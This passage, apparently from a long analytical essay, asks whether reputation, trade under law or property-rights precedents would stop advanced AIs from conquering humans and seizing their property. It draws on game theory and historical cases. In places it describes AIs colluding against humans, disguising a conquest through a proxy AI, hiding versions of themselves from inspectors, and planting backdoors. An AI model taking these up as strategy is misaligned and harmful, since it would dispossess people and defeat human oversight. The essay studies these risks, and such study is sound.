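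Experiments so far give more evidence on whether AI alliances hold together than on whether they would protect anyone. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 trials in which agents using GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 formed groups. They called an outcome stable if no agent would have preferred to switch groups on its own. With ordinary instructions, 41.8% of outcomes were stable. This rose to 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when they followed a procedure designed for choosing coalitions.

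Those models are several generations old, but the gap between methods may still be relevant. If better reasoning makes alliances more stable, it could help AIs defend humans or divide up human property. In these games, an agent's payoff depends on who is in its group, so agents can't lure partners away by offering a better split, whereas they can in the example with two AIs and humans.

*Colosseum* (2026) tests for secret cooperation more directly. Its agents work on joint tasks modeled on hospitals, software development and workplace logistics, and one measure compares a coalition's results with those of the rest of the group. A score of 0.5 is a tie, and a higher score means the coalition did better. A similar test could show whether AI agents favor one another over human partners, particularly if the humans contributed less and less to the task.

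### How long a close race might last

In late 2026, several companies have AI models of broadly similar ability. This makes an early attack by one AI riskier than if a single developer were far ahead. But these models still depend on people, and models of similar ability could control very different numbers of chips and robots in a war.

A small lead could also become a large one if growth sped up. Suppose one AI is always three months ahead of another, and humans have 15% of total strength. If the AIs' strength doubles every year, the leader is only 1.19 times as strong as its rival. The three parties then have shares of about 46%, 39% and 15%, so humans can still decide which side is stronger. If strength doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as strong as its rival. The shares become about 76%, 9% and 15%, and the rival and humans can't stop the leader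 even if they work together perfectly.

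## Would a record of conquest worsen the AI's later bargains?

An AI that has taken what humans own may still have to deal with others who know what it did. Rival AIs that it hasn't fought might want to trade with it or join it in building something none of them could build alone. If they trust it less because of how it treated humans, they will demand more guarantees, offer worse terms or refuse to deal. This *reputation cost* is part of *k* in the bargaining model.

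### How past behavior becomes a reputation

It is hard to explain why a rational party should care about anyone's past. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this with a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. One town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing, but an early one might scare off later competitors. In the last town, no later competitors remain, so the chain will share. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there would change nothing in the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the chain never fights.

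Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain's owner enjoys price wars. An ordinary owner can then gain by acting as if he enjoys them too. If he shared a market even once, every later competitor would know that he was ordinary and would move in. He would therefore rather fight, and competitors who understand this stay away. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner enjoys price wars is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

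Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behavior. Suppose the chain fights every challenger, and each competitor could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would get from a shared market. If competitors start with a doubt of one in a thousand, at most four will challenge the chain, however many markets it has. Even if the doubt is one in a billion, at most fourteen will.

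The same reasoning can support good behavior. Other AIs may be unsure whether a powerful AI would leave weaker parties alone even when it could gain by robbing them. An AI that would rob them can then benefit from acting like one that wouldn't, because restraint keeps the others willing to deal with it and a single conquest would reveal its true disposition.

But such restraint reveals little about the AI's goals. In Kreps and Wilson's model, both kinds of owner behave identically while many towns remain, so competitors couldn't tell from a price war which kind they faced, though they could if the chain backed down. The ordinary owner starts to give in only when few towns are left. An AI that spared humans only for its reputation might likewise behave perfectly until it had few valuable dealings left.

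### When restraint pays

Let *G* be what an AI would gain by conquering humans, minus all its other costs. Let *v* be how much more it could achieve in each period by cooperating with its later partners than without them, and β again be the weight it gives to the next period. If the partners cooperate forever, starting next period, their cooperation is worth β*v* / (1 − β), by the same sum that gave the value of secure control in Saklakov's model.

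If the AI conquers humans, it gains *G* immediately, but there is a probability π that its partners withdraw for good because of the conquest. It then expects

*G* + (1 − π)β*v* / (1 − β).

Restraint is the better choice if the cooperation that the AI expects to lose is worth more than the conquest:

πβ*v* / (1 − β) > *G*.

Suppose *G* is 100, *v* is 2 and β is 0.99, so all future cooperation is worth 198. If π is 0.5, the AI expects to lose 99, and conquest is slightly better. If π is 0.6, it expects to lose about 119, and restraint is better. Milgrom and Roberts give a condition of the same form for a chain that faces an endless series of competitors. A price war is worth its cost if the later profits it protects exceed that cost.

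| β | *v* | Value of all later cooperation | Chance of withdrawal needed to deter a conquest worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 198 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 396 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | Even certain withdrawal is not enough |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | Even certain withdrawal is not enough |
| 0.999 | 2 | 1,998 | 5% |

An AI's patience helps humans here because, although a patient AI would hardly mind spending a few years rebuilding its factories after a conquest, it would mind a great deal if others never trusted it again.

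Even if every partner withdrew, they would have to stay away for about 70 periods to make the conquest unprofitable. If they returned after 50, the AI would lose only about 78. The partners also lose by refusing to trade, so each would be tempted to return early and hope that the others kept up the boycott.

Partners could also keep dealing with the AI, but on worse terms. If they demanded guarantees that took away 60% of *v* in every period, the AI's expected loss would be the same as from a 60% chance of complete withdrawal.

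To compare this with the earlier examples, suppose everything at stake is worth 2,000 to the AI. Human property worth 100 is then 5% of the total, and a reputation cost of 119 is about 6%, slightly more than the 5% that people needed to keep their old standard of living. The reputation cost is a scaling cost only if the partners' cooperation becomes more valuable as the AI grows.

### What has to be true of the later partners

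The condition can hold only if π and *v* are both large enough, and that depends on four things:

- The AI will have later partners who can withhold something it wants.
- They learn what it did to humans.
- They treat this as evidence of how it will treat them.
- They have no better way to judge it.

Dominance can leave an AI without any such partners. An AI that can take what it wants from everyone doesn't need their trust, so *v* is zero. An AI that is dominant only over humans may still depend on rivals of its own size, so its concern for its reputation protects humans more in a world with several strong AIs. But the conquest might make those rivals less important. If the seized mines and power stations could replace half of what the AI's partners supplied, *v* would fall from 2 to 1. The AI would then lose at most 99 even if every partner left, so a conquest worth 100 would leave it better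 off. An AI with no rivals left might still consider how unknown observers, such as aliens, would react, but it would have no known partner to lose.

If an AI conquers one country at a time, the remaining countries are its later bargaining partners. The protection this gives them tends to unravel as the chain store's threats do. Once only one country is left, sparing it can't improve the AI's reputation with anyone else. The second-to-last country can foresee this, so it can't count on being spared either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Doubt about the AI's motives can stop the unraveling while many countries remain, but it may not protect the last few.

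Rivals on the same planet would almost certainly notice a war. They might find it harder to interpret a gradual takeover in which the AI bought most of what people owned and seized the rest on a legal pretext. Partners that the AI met much later might have to rely on records that it controlled. The AI could also have a separate AI carry out the conquest and then disown that AI, leaving others to work out which of the two to blame.

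Even partners who know exactly how an AI treated humans may not expect it to treat them the same way. Suppose they initially think the AI is equally likely to be opportunistic or trustworthy, and that an opportunistic AI would seize human property with a probability of 80% and a trustworthy one with a probability of 10%. If the AI does seize it, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, their estimate that it is opportunistic should rise from 50% to 89%. But they might believe that even a trustworthy AI, which keeps every promise to its equals, would probably rob people who have nothing to offer it. If they put that probability at 70% instead of 10%, the same seizure should raise their estimate only to 53%.

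Human powers have often kept such a double standard without losing much trust. In the nineteenth century, the United States repeatedly broke treaties with Native American nations, yet European investors kept buying its bonds. They apparently didn't expect it to treat them the same way. A weak AI that might one day be in humans' position would have more reason to worry.

Partners may also have better evidence than the AI's history. If AIs can inspect one another's code, or run copies of one another through tests, they might learn more from an hour of testing than from the record of a war. Reputation could still matter somewhat. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a chain store may fight to protect its reputation even if every competitor knows that it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure what the others know. An AI, too, might protect its record because it couldn't tell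 how much its partners had already found out.

The value of π can fall quickly when several of these conditions are uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that partners learn of the conquest, a 70% chance that they would then see it as a reason to withdraw, and an 80% chance that inspecting the AI doesn't reassure them. If these chances are independent, π is about 50%, and conquest is barely worthwhile in the main example.

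### How conquest can improve an AI's bargaining position

In both of the 1982 papers, the chain profits from a reputation for aggression. An AI could too. Others who had watched it conquer humans might trust it less but be quicker to give up territory it demanded.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that conquering humans frightens others into concessions worth 1 to the AI in every period. At β = 0.99, the expected value of those concessions is about 20. If π is 0.6, the AI still expects to lose cooperation worth 119, but the concessions reduce its net loss to 99, so a conquest worth 100 is worthwhile again.

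In the thirteenth century, Mongol armies often spared cities that surrendered and massacred the people of cities that resisted, and news of the massacres persuaded other cities to surrender. This works only if the conqueror carries out its threats and keeps its promises to those who submit. An AI that wanted such a reputation would therefore have a reason to spare humans who surrendered. It would have no similar reason to leave them their property or self-government, since taking these would show others the terms of surrender without discouraging them from accepting.

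A reputation for toughness is less useful against opponents who have their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also model a chain and a competitor that are each unsure how tough the other is. Whichever gives in first reveals its weakness and has to keep giving in, so both may continue a price war that is losing them money. Two AIs determined never to look weak could end up in a war over something neither cared much about. Frightened rivals might also ally against the conqueror instead of submitting.

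Whether an AI does better by being trusted or feared depends on what it wants from others. It needs their trust if it wants them to pay in advance, share designs or let its machines into their data centers. If it only wants them to leave a piece of land, fear is enough. A more dominant AI can get more of what it wants through fear.

### Do states judge one another by their records?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a state's past conduct affects how other states treat it. Most of the evidence concerns resolve, meaning a state's willingness to fight rather than back down.

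Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), doubts that states earn a reputation for weakness by backing down. He starts from a finding in psychology that people tend to explain behavior they dislike by the other person's character, and behavior they like by the circumstances. Opponents welcome an adversary's retreat, so Mercer expects them to attribute it to circumstances and not to count on another. He compared this prediction with what leaders and diplomats wrote about one another during three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. He concluded that adversaries seldom got a reputation for lacking resolve.

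If AIs judge one another as people do, Mercer's theory implies that partners who disliked the conquest of humans would attribute it to the AI's character, and they might then withdraw. Partners who were glad to see humans out of the way would attribute it to circumstances. If the AI left humans alone, those who approved would give it little credit, because they would assume it had no choice.

Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argues that leaders in a crisis look at the other side's present power and interests and largely ignore its record. He studied German decisions before the Second World War, the crises over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In each case he compared what leaders said in private with what they would have thought if they had relied on past behavior. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for Western troops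 to leave Berlin, then let the deadlines pass. If American and British officials had relied on his record, they should have taken his threats less and less seriously. Press found that they took them more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. In terms of the four conditions, these officials thought they had a better way to judge Khrushchev than by his record.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), reply that Mercer and Press were wrong to look for the effects of reputation within crises. A state known for resolve will face few challenges, so much of the effect of reputation is to prevent crises. By the time a crisis begins, the challenger has already taken the other side's record into account. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used data on many militarized disputes to test whether a state's past conduct predicted how often others challenged it later. States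 that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, even after the researchers controlled for other influences such as military power.

Both sides could be right, because the statistical study is better suited to finding effects on whether disputes start, and the case studies are better suited to finding what leaders think about once disputes have started. However, a state may back down because of a weakness that the data don't capture, and the same weakness could invite the next challenge. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result also supports the fear of looking weak at least as well as it supports restraint, because a state that expects more challenges after it backs down has a reason to fight.

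Evidence on trustworthiness is closer to what would restrain an AI. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz examined three centuries of lending to governments. He found that investors charged untested borrowers higher interest rates, lowered those rates as the borrowers built a record of repayment, and treated those that had defaulted without good reason as bad risks. But a government that defaults harms lenders, and other lenders can easily imagine themselves in the same position, whereas an AI that conquered humans would have harmed a different kind of party from the ones it hoped to deal with next.

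### Would trade under law work better than reputation?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who applied the bargaining model of war to AIs, look for a firmer basis for peace. They propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them.

One model starts with a world in which companies own AIs and can delete any whose goals don't suit them. Humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

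A contract not to attack wouldn't protect either side, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so peace is worth more than attacking.

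That calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds of trade were needed. With their numbers, however, discounting caps the total value of trade. At β = 0.99, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300. For the total to exceed 5,000, β must be above 0.9994 or, if β stays at 0.99, each trade must be worth more than 50.

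The chance that humans become unnecessary has a similar effect. Even if an AI cared about the distant future as much as the present, a 1% chance in each round that machines take over the last useful human job would again reduce the value of trade to 300. Salib accepts that a foreseeable end to trade is dangerous. If both sides can predict a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, they will expect a war then and have a reason to start it now.

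Even if trade is worth more than conquest, each side will keep the peace only if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could exploit them instead. Since humans would be giving something up, this would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking the law.

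Rights could make a later conflict worse if an AI used its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because the violation might do no immediate harm.

They do not claim that any of this would restrain AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. If the first candidates for rights were that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They also accept that the rights would stop protecting people once human labor had no value, because seizing human resources would again be the AI's best strategy. They hope comparative advantage will delay this for a long time.

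Humans could still sell an AI their land and minerals, but, as Salib and Goldstein point out, that trade ends once the AI has bought what it wants. Leasing the land would keep the trade going but wouldn't make it safer, because an AI that seized the land would no longer have to pay rent.

They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Salib adds that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's resources but prefers to buy its coffee. This comparison fits an AI with labor independence less well, because the AI could pick the coffee without human workers.

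In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, host Daniel Filan (2025) asked whether reputation could keep parties honest without legal rights. Suing a company over a small sum usually costs more than the customer lost, so Filan thinks companies behave well partly because customers can tell everyone when they don't. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in today's economy, but argued that it depends on law. He said that if Apple could not enforce large contracts, and anyone with the passwords to its bank accounts could legally take the money, its reputation might still bring it some business, but strangers would find it much harder to build a complex economy together.

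No court would have power over a dominant AI, so its later partners could judge it only by its reputation. If there were just a few partners, that might be enough. Salib refers to *Order Without Law* (1991), in which the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how neighbors in rural California settled disputes over stray cattle with little help from the law. They could do this because they knew one another and expected to keep dealing with each other for years. A handful of powerful AIs might be in much the same position.

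However, such customs mainly protect the group's members. Ellickson also studied nineteenth-century whalers, who had firm rules about which ship owned a harpooned whale but no rules limiting how many whales they killed. A small group of AIs could likewise have excellent reputations with one another while agreeing that human property belongs to whichever of them takes it first.

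## Would seizing human property make AIs fear for their own?

Humans own almost everything today, under laws that AIs might one day rely on too. If AIs took it all, they would show that owners under those laws can lose everything, and each AI might wonder whether it would be next. The whalers could kill whales without weakening their trust in one another over who owned a harpooned one, because whales had never been owners themselves. Unlike a reputation cost, this insecurity doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the attacker, and it could affect even an AI that took no part in the seizure.

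### Why robbing one group could threaten every owner

Guive Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, where non-federal wealth totals about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Each of the other Americans would gain about $3,000. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because people everywhere would fear for their own property after such a seizure. People would then work and invest less, leaving less to buy with the seized wealth.

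Humans could be in Alaska's position even if they did no work. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs wanting to hire people, but in Assadi's version humans could live entirely on rents and dividends. They would be protected because AIs would hold land, shares and savings under the same law. AIs have no such rights today, and Assadi wants to grant them to AIs with lasting goals of their own. An AI that owned nothing would have no property to lose if property rights collapsed.

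The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared choosing which robots to live among to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbors who respect their property. He argued that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, people could live comfortably on their savings even among far more capable robots. His companion post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, suggests that modest savings and secure property rights could also keep many of these people's descendants alive.

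Hanson says little about why robots would keep to one law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* proposes that law works because most of the powerful are committed to siding with any victim. To rob a minority, plotters must win over a majority before anyone reports them. If each AI they approach has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, a plot that needs two recruits has a 90% chance of staying secret, but one that needs fifty has only an 8% chance. Even a plot that was sure to succeed would leave the winners more exposed, because they would belong to a smaller group that had already robbed one minority, which would make the next robbery easier to organize.

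A simple calculation shows how much fear it would take to protect humans. Suppose humans own a share *x* of all property, and *n* equally large AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it, each AI's wealth rises from (1 − *x*)/*n* to 1/*n*. Let ε be the chance that an AI later loses everything because of the precedent. Seizing then pays only if

(1 − ε)/*n* > (1 − *x*)/*n*, or ε < *x*.

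If humans own 5% of all property, a 6% chance that an AI's own property will be seized next is enough to deter it from seizing theirs. If humans own 1%, a 2% chance is more than enough. The number of AIs doesn't matter, because an AI with less to lose also gets a smaller share of what is seized. As an AI grows richer, it has more to lose from setting this precedent. But the precedent protects humans only if the chance of an AI losing its property next stays above the share of property humans own, and critics think that chance would be close to zero.

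Assadi's main evidence for the damage comes from Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. In Filan's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war caused some of that decline. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner at once, so the case shows that general insecurity is ruinous, but not that robbing a single group would make other owners feel insecure.

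### Which owners could AIs agree to protect?

A seizure would frighten AIs less if they could agree on a new rule that clearly protected the remaining owners. The rule would have to be a focal point, a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious choice. Assadi considers three candidates.

One possible rule is that a single AI owns everything. That AI would need no property law, because it would have nobody to make agreements with. It could impose this rule only if it got far ahead of all the others. Assadi thinks this might happen if AIs improved their own software explosively. For each improvement to speed up the next, software efficiency must double more than once each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles less than once, progress slows down. He thinks recent progress is about as likely as not to have passed that threshold, but chips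 and data were also increasing at the time. A sudden explosion would have to rely on existing chips, so he puts its chance at only 5–10%. He admits that the underlying estimates are very noisy.

Another candidate would protect only the AIs that are best at making deals with one another. If AIs have many levels of this skill, it isn't obvious where to put the cutoff, and an AI just above it would have to worry that the others would raise it. Assadi also doubts that a gap in sophistication is enough to cause robbery. Amazon uses legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. However, he lives under a government that is stronger than Amazon and would punish the theft. The example shows that enforced laws can protect unsophisticated people, but the dispute is about whether AIs would keep enforcing those laws for humans.

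The third rule, which is the easiest to state and apply, would protect all AIs and no humans. Assadi replies that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and that alliances might include both humans and AIs. He thinks "AIs only" becomes an obvious rule mainly if humans deny AIs rights, since all AIs would then have the same grievance.

Filan also raises the possibility of protecting only owners who still do useful work. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will one day be obsolete too, and will then have savings but no job, like humans. How much this worries them depends on how soon they expect it and how patient they are. If obsolescence is 30 years away, an AI with a δ of 0.99 weighs a loss then at 74% of a loss today, while an AI with a δ of 0.9 weighs it at only 4%. If obsolescence is three years away, even the less patient AI weighs the loss at 73%. Rapid progress therefore makes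 the precedent of seizing human property more frightening to AIs, except those that don't expect to become obsolete.

Assadi says those top AIs might still hesitate because weaker AIs could stop work or demand higher pay after seeing what happened to humans. Filan objects that the top AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that weaker AIs might destroy their own data centers first. Assadi adds that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the top AIs would have to build replacements.

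### Why taking a hen's eggs doesn't alarm the neighbors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the precedent would frighten nobody. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the book's website, they point out that nobody concludes a man is a thief when he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. AIs could likewise respect one another's property without recognizing a human claim to most of the Earth. In the calculation above, ε would then be close to zero, so the precedent would give human property almost no protection.

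Assadi says people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace: if ants could understand one, people would pay them to clean pipes. Filan replies that animals do seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answers that animals don't spare others either. He adds that most people have never thought that a stronger being might later treat them as they treated animals, whereas AIs will always know that better AIs are coming. Filan points out that people who work on AI risk do expect stronger beings, and most of them still eat meat. His evidence is only an impression of one community, but it suggests that people can expect stronger beings to treat them this way without changing how they treat weaker ones.

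Taking a hen's eggs breaks no property law because hens own nothing, whereas humans would start out as owners in the same land and share registers as the AIs. To dispossess them, AIs would have to change or ignore the law behind their own titles. That could be risky, especially while AIs were still unsure which rule the others would adopt next. The risk would matter less once it was settled that only AIs could own property.

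### Could AIs trust one another without the old law?

AIs might also have better ways to judge one another than by how each had treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check that they were honest. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy. They might also jointly build a new AI to represent all their interests, or merge.

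*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes what such a joint successor might be like. Its makers would hand over all their resources to it, and its goals would be a weighted sum of theirs. An AI that contributed 30% of the resources might, for instance, get 30% of the weight. No maker could then rob another, because none would own anything separately. Humans couldn't safely join, since they wouldn't know how to check whether the proposed successor would serve them.

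Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing their weights wouldn't make their promises fully reliable. A jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, might contain a weakness that one party secretly put there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows how whoever trains a model can give it a hidden trigger that no practical amount of testing will reveal, assuming standard cryptography is secure. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who could read all the weights wouldn't find it. But in the paper's setup, one party trains the model alone. AIs that watched every step of the training, or built the enforcer from parts they fully understood, might do better.

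A more basic difficulty is that an AI can show others one version of itself and hide another. Inspectors would have to know that they had seen every copy of the AI and every data center it controlled. *A common sense argument* accepts that AIs might try to sabotage a joint successor, but says they would probably overcome this problem, since states sometimes keep treaties.

Assadi is probably right that these methods wouldn't remove every obstacle to cooperation, but they may not have to. If humans own 5% of everything and AIs want to take it, inspection only has to bring each AI's added risk of having its own property seized next below 5%. If humans own 0.1%, the added risk has to be below 0.1%, which is much harder to achieve.

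Strong parties can also shut out weaker ones without any special technology. *A common sense argument* attributes this to communication, because rivals who constantly negotiate with each other have many chances to make a better offer than an outsider who seldom gets to speak. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. These governments cooperated against outsiders even though they could not keep the peace among themselves, as the world war they fought thirty years later showed.

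### Did earlier seizures make other owners less safe?

Nobody conspires to rob the elderly or the left-handed, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that this is poor evidence for the power of law, because empathy could also explain it. The same doubt applies to Alaska. Seizures from groups that the takers cared little about are better evidence, and Assadi discusses three such cases.

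The Cherokees had done much of what American officials asked of them. By 1828 they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned plantations and slaves. Georgia nevertheless gave their land to white citizens by lottery. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the state ignored the ruling. The army forced out about 16,000 Cherokees in 1838, and thousands of them died. Assadi contrasts this with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of teaching Native nations to farm intensively so that they could give up most of their land without harm. He blames the change on Andrew Jackson's racism and on a failure to police settlers, and thinks it hurt the United States because other nations stopped trusting its offers.

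Historians see less of a break. In *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999), Anthony Wallace traces removal back to Jefferson, who suggested in 1803 encouraging Native leaders to run up debts they could pay only with land. Removal led to the Second Seminole War, which lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But lost trust may not be the main reason that later treaties gave way to fighting. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that the United States negotiated less as its standing army grew and reduced the burden of fighting on settlers.

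White owners don't seem to have become less secure. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes how northern investors put money into land taken from Native nations in the South, which they would hardly have done if they had expected to lose their own property next. Other Native nations had good reason to be afraid. The government also removed Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles in the 1830s, and after 1887 Native Americans lost about two thirds of their remaining land under a policy of dividing up reservations. The precedent threatened only owners on the same side of the racial line as the first victims.

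British India fits Assadi's argument better. He points out that the British left many Indian rulers their lands, and that the royal family of Hyderabad lost its state only in 1948, after the British had gone. The British had earlier tried taking more. Between 1848 and 1856, Governor-General Dalhousie annexed several states, often by refusing to recognize a ruler's adopted heir, and officials in newly annexed Awadh took villages from large landholders. When Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, many dispossessed rulers and landholders joined them. The British then promised to respect the remaining princes' treaties and restored most of the Awadh landholders' estates, as Thomas Metcalf describes in *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964).

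So taking property from some Indian owners did prove dangerous, mainly because of people who had already lost something. Most of the princes who still had their states stayed loyal or kept out of the fighting. The British also needed Indian taxpayers, soldiers and local rulers. Assadi's other examples of lenient conquerors also had a use for the people they spared. In the interview with Filan, he says that the Mongols spared China's farmers in order to tax them, and that the Spanish made Aztec royals into nobles because it made Mexico easier to run. An AI that needed no human workers would have neither reason.

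Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. British colonists arrived in 1803 and within about thirty years had killed or exiled most of the island's people. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities who could take part. Henry Reynolds disputes this in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), describing how the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with Aboriginal groups in the early 1830s, and how exiles petitioned Queen Victoria in 1846, saying that the colonists had broken an agreement with them. Many people living today are descended from the Tasmanians, so they did not die out.

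The seizure made the colonists' farms safer by ending years of attacks on them, but it didn't make other Aboriginal owners safer. When colonists from Tasmania signed a treaty in 1835 to buy land from Aboriginal people near what is now Melbourne, the governor of New South Wales declared the treaty void, saying the land belonged to the Crown.

The three cases differ in what the conquerors wanted. Patrick Wolfe, in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), argues that settlers mainly want land, so the people already living on it are in their way. That describes Georgia and Tasmania much better than India, and is closer to the position of an AI that needs no human workers. The Cherokee case is especially worrying for Assadi's argument, because the Cherokees already had treaties, property and a US Supreme Court victory when the United States expelled them.

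### What would keep humans from being easy to single out

The Cherokees used American courts but remained a separate nation under separate laws, so Georgians could take Cherokee land without questioning their own titles. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against this kind of division, because if one boundary is much clearer than any other, people on the safe side can treat a seizure as a special case. The essay therefore expresses hope for a great variety of robots and of robot-human mixtures, and warns against giving robots and humans different laws.

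That advice conflicts with some proposals for controlling AIs. The special duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to AI rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, would mark AIs as a separate class of owner. So would a compromise that Assadi mentions, in which AIs must give part of their wages to their creators. These rules might be worth having anyway, but they would also give AIs a shared grievance and a ready-made line between themselves and human owners. Giving AIs no rights at all would be worse in both respects. *The logic of commitment* argues that citizens who abandon the law when it is inconvenient can no longer rely on one another to enforce it when they need it. AIs would have that reason to uphold the law only if it also protected them.

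The way AIs enter the economy could blur or sharpen the boundary between human and AI property. Assadi expects them to enter gradually because their abilities are so uneven. At the start of 2026, when he wrote, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He thinks AIs and humans would work in the same organizations and hold property under the same rules for a long time. But a shared system isn't enough to protect human property if its records show which owners are human, because AIs could then cancel only those owners' shares. Human property would be harder to separate if AIs had lent money against it or owned companies jointly with people. An AI bank that had financed a million human homes would lose its borrowers in a seizure, and other AIs might lose their deposits.

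The number of AIs also matters, but more is not always safer. Political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, whose differing positions make it hard to solve. Three powerful AIs could coordinate to defend rights, or to rob humans, much more easily than three thousand could. But with many AIs, at least one is more likely to try seizing property on its own. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. With 20 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%, and with 200 it is 63%. He worries that the first seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. Assadi thinks they might instead police one another to protect the system.

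It also matters whether the AIs would be safe from one another without humans. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study this kind of problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Suppose three AIs have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and anyone with more than half of the remaining strength can rob the rest. Any two of them could rob the third, but the stronger of the two could then rob its partner. The weaker one can foresee this and refuses, so all three are safe. If we add humans with a strength of 0.5, the three AIs can rob them and still be safe from one another. But with only two AIs, the weaker one might still need humans as allies against its rival, as in the earlier example of two AIs and a weaker third party.

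Assadi doesn't expect property rights to make humans completely safe. He told Filan that the chance of an outcome like human extinction or slavery would be roughly 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He also expects future wars in which some owners lose some of their property.

Unlike most other costs of conflict, AIs' fear that their own property would be seized next would protect human property more directly than human lives, and it might do little to preserve human power. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans who live on their investments to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Within two centuries they had lost their dominance, even in countries where nobody took their land by force, because most of the new wealth came from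 factories and railways that other people owned. Several readers objected that many aristocrats' heirs are still rich. Humans could likewise keep all their property and live well on the income while AIs made the decisions.

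## Could unknown observers give an AI reason for restraint?

An AI that controlled all of Earth would have no rival owners to alarm by seizing human property, and no known partner whose trust it could lose. It might still wonder who else would learn what it had done. It could one day meet an alien civilization, or it could be inside a simulation, a computer-generated world whose makers are testing it. Distant agents that reason much as it does might also be making the same choice about their own creators. The AI may think all of these possibilities unlikely, but sparing people could take so few of its resources that even a small chance that one of them is real would matter.

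### What a tiny chance can pay for

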